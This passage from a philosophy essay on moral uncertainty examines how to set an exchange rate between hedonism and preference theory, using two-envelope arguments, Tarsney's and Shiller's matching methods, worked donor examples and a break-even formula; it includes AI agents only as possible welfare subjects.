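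Finnveden accepts that this removes the problem, but says that anyone who relies on it has to state how good or bad they expected experience to be before they had any, and then work out whether their own was a surprise. Finnveden has never seen anyone try, and suspects that the exercise makes no sense because the question is about values and has no common unit. The reply is serious because the researchers who fixed human welfare at 1 did not start from such expectations.

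Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, traces the bad arguments about envelopes to three kinds of mistake. They are formal errors, such as using one term for two different amounts, ignoring uncertainty about a unit of measurement or variation in it, and using an invalid decision rule. The second kind fits titotal's case, where the human treats the human neuron count as a fixed unit without asking whether it is high or low for a spacefaring species. If it is high, the alien probably has fewer neurons.

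In both discussions, St. Jules offers a different defence, arguing that nobody is ever in the position Finnveden describes, because people form their idea of suffering from their own suffering. The alien's idea comes from its own experience and may pick out something slightly different. The two then disagree about what matters, much as a hedonist and a preference theorist do, and neither has made a mistake.

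A commenter on St. Jules's post makes the point with an example of two people who want to do as much good as possible. Both think that one of two programmes, bednets or deworming pills, is twice as good as the other, and that each is equally likely to be the better one. One person studies bednets and the other studies deworming, and each becomes 10 percent more effective in their own field. Each then holds the value of the familiar programme fixed, calculates that the other is worth 1.25 times as much in expectation, and switches. Both lose the benefit of their training, and both would have promised in advance not to switch.

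St. Jules answers that they could trade, each agreeing to stay put. When the commenter rules out trade, St. Jules is less sure but still reluctant to bind a future self to a choice that will look wrong at the time.

### From one theory to two

Shiller's reply does not apply to the exchange rate between hedonism and preference theory. A migraine gives Nora evidence about how bad migraines are, and she could in principle compare the pain she feels with the pain she expected. No experience gives her such evidence about the rate. However much pain she feels and however many of her wishes go unsatisfied, a satisfied wish still has no value in itself under hedonism. To form and revise expectations about the rate, she would need a single scale for the goods of both theories, which she does not have.

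St. Jules's reply carries over more easily because it already treats the human and the alien as having different standards. But on that reply, the human rate has no authority over anyone else. Suppose the AI agents feel a little after all, so that their project scores 1 on hedonism and 40 on preference theory. Suppose also that they calibrate on their own options, which have a range of 1 on hedonism and 40 on preference theory. Their rate is then 1/40, or 0.025. They agree with Nora about every score and also have a credence of 0.6 in preference theory. The table gives expected choice-worthiness in hedonic units.

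| Option | At Nora's rate of 1 | At the agents' rate of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's beach holiday | 6.4 | 4.06 |
| Nora's family history | 7.6 | 1.75 |
| The agents' project | 24.4 | 1 |

Nora thinks the agents' project matters most, and the agents think her beach holiday does, just as the human and the alien each try to save the other's friend. This pattern arises because pleasure is scarce in the agents' options, so equalizing the ranges makes each unit of pleasure count for a lot. Neither side can appeal to private evidence, because their disagreement comes only from measuring spread over different sets.

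St. Jules allows that an AI could be in the position Finnveden describes, with no experience of its own, and suggests that it could use a moral parliament or another method that needs no common unit. A commenter on St. Jules's post describes an unfeeling robot that learns about welfare by interviewing people. It might find out that a broken arm is ten times as bad as a stubbed toe, but not how bad either one is. The commenter thinks all theories of welfare are in the robot's position. St. Jules denies this because humans have felt the pain of a stubbed toe. But Nora is no better placed than the robot to find the rate between hedonism and preference theory. She can compare pains with pains and wishes with wishes, but she can't learn from her experience how the two theories' units compare. So she too would do well to use a method that needs no common unit.

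### Matching theories on shared reasons

The human rate would be better justified if it were based on what the two theories value. Shiller's method of matching theories that value something for exactly the same reasons can make a large difference to a decision. A reader of the post gave an example with a 50 percent chance that hedonism is true. If it is true, an animal charity does 500 times as much good as a global health charity. If it is false, the health charity does 1,000 times as much good as the animal charity. Shiller replied by replacing the vague possibility that hedonism is false with a theory that gives pain exactly as much weight as hedonism does and also gives weight to human flourishing.

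| Theory | Animal charity | Global health charity |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 500 | 1 |
| Alternative in the reader's example | 1 | 1,000 |
| Hedonism plus flourishing | 500 | 1,000 |

With equal credence in hedonism and the reader's alternative, the health charity wins by 500.5 to 250.5. With Shiller's alternative instead, it wins by only 500.5 to 500. In the reader's version, the animals' pain counted for almost nothing on the second theory, though nobody had given a reason for that. Shiller's method doesn't prevent fanaticism. A theory that valued virtue 10,000 times as much as pleasure could still swamp hedonism, and Shiller accepts this.

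Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* explains when such matching is legitimate. In one example, Clara is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. She can use pleasure as the common unit, count it in full, and multiply the value of beauty by her credence that it counts. This works only because she has no doubt about why pleasure matters or how much. If instead she accepted hedonism only if value is an objective feature of the world, and the theory that includes beauty only if value depends on what people happen to care about, pleasure would have a different source of value on each theory. She would then have no clear reason to think that it matters equally on both.

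Tarsney also suggests a way to connect theories that share no good. Someone with some credence in a theory that values both pleasure and knowledge can use it to link a theory that values only pleasure to one that values only knowledge. Nora could use a mixed theory of welfare in the same way. Suppose it values pleasure for how it feels and satisfied preferences because she wants them, and makes each preference unit worth two hedonic units. Matching hedonism to the mixed theory on pleasure, and preference theory to it on preferences, gives a rate of 2. Abel carried over his weighting of pleasure and accomplishment in this way, and the result doesn't depend on the list of options.

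The link works only if the mixed theories she takes seriously have the same rate. If she gives equal credence to one with a rate of 2 and one with a rate of 1/2, the average depends on which good's value she fixes, as it did with the two elephants and the human.

Riedener, whom St. Jules quotes, proposes a more general rule that we should not assume, without an explanation, that we have always badly misjudged the strength of our everyday moral reasons. Under this rule, someone unsure whether it is good to create new happy people, or only to benefit people who already exist, should give the reasons to benefit existing people the same strength on both views. St. Jules doubts that this works when two views ground value in fundamentally different things, which may well be true of hedonism and preference theory.

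Riedener's rule does narrow Tom's options. If he comes to doubt hedonism, he should not suppose that ordinary headaches matter far more or far less than he always thought. Matching the two theories on a headache gave a rate of 2, and matching them on a dull week gave 8. Both are everyday cases and neither is a better standard than the other, so he might accept any rate from 2 to 8. With equal credence in the two theories, he should burn the letters only if the rate is below 4/3, which rules that option out. But he still can't choose between telling Nora the outline and showing her everything, because the break-even rate between those is 3, which is within his range.

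Tarsney calls a partial result of this kind rough comparability. In one example, Simone is unsure between utilitarianism and a theory that gives people below some threshold of welfare twice the weight of people above it. Compared with utilitarianism, the second theory might count the worse off double, the better off half, or something in between, so it gives the worse off between one and two times the weight that utilitarianism does.

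Suppose Simone can give 8 units to someone below the threshold or 10 to someone above it. At every permitted weight, she should help the worse-off person if her credence in the second theory is over 40 percent, and the better-off person if it is under 25 percent. Between those figures, the answer depends on the exact weight.

### Reporting the break-even rate

When no shared reason fixes the rate, a donor can work out the rate at which the decision changes. For two options, the formula is

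break-even rate = ((1 − p) / p) × (hedonic units given up / preference units gained)

where p is the credence in preference theory. Take the earlier choice between a person who would gain 10 units on each theory, a hen who would gain 16 hedonic and 2 preference units, and an affectless agent who would gain 16 preference units. The table gives the rates at which each is the best choice.

| Credence in preference theory | Hen | Person | Agent |
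|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 6.75 | 6.75 to 15 | Above 15 |
| 0.5 | Below 0.75 | 0.75 to 1.67 | Above 1.67 |
| 0.9 | Below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.19 | Above 0.19 |

At a credence of 0.1, the human rate of 1 and the wider rate of 0.25 both favour the hen, and at 0.9 both favour the agent. At 0.5, the human rate favours the person but the wider rate favours the hen. A donor with a credence of 0.5 should therefore say that the choice depends on the calibration set, while donors with credences of 0.1 or 0.9 can decide without settling the dispute over humans and AI agents. The human sets from the previous section also disagree at a credence of 0.5, where a rate of 0.5 favours the hen, a rate of 1 favours the person and a rate of 4.2 favours the agent.

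When plausible exchange rates fall on both sides of a break-even rate, the donor can't choose by that rate alone. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* discusses several rules for choosing when a theory's values are imprecise. One of them, V-admissibility, comes from Levi's work and permits any option that is best on at least one acceptable way of making the values precise. We can apply it to an imprecise exchange rate by permitting any option that is best at some acceptable rate.

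Following this rule one decision at a time can leave someone worse off on both theories. Suppose Nora has equal credence in the two theories and accepts any rate from 0.5 to 2. She may first give up 4 preference units to gain 4 hedonic units, because that is worthwhile at any rate below 1. She may then give up 5 hedonic units to gain 3 preference units, because that is worthwhile at any rate above 5/3. After both choices she has lost one unit on each theory.

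Weatherson's stricter rule, Caprice, prevents this by permitting a sequence of choices only if a single acceptable way of making the values precise supports all of them. Nora may then make either exchange but not both. She can report the break-even rate for a single decision and leave the exact rate open, but over a series of decisions she has to choose as if she had one rate throughout. She could use the human rate of 1, which falls within her range, as long as she doesn't change it when she hears about a new kind of agent.
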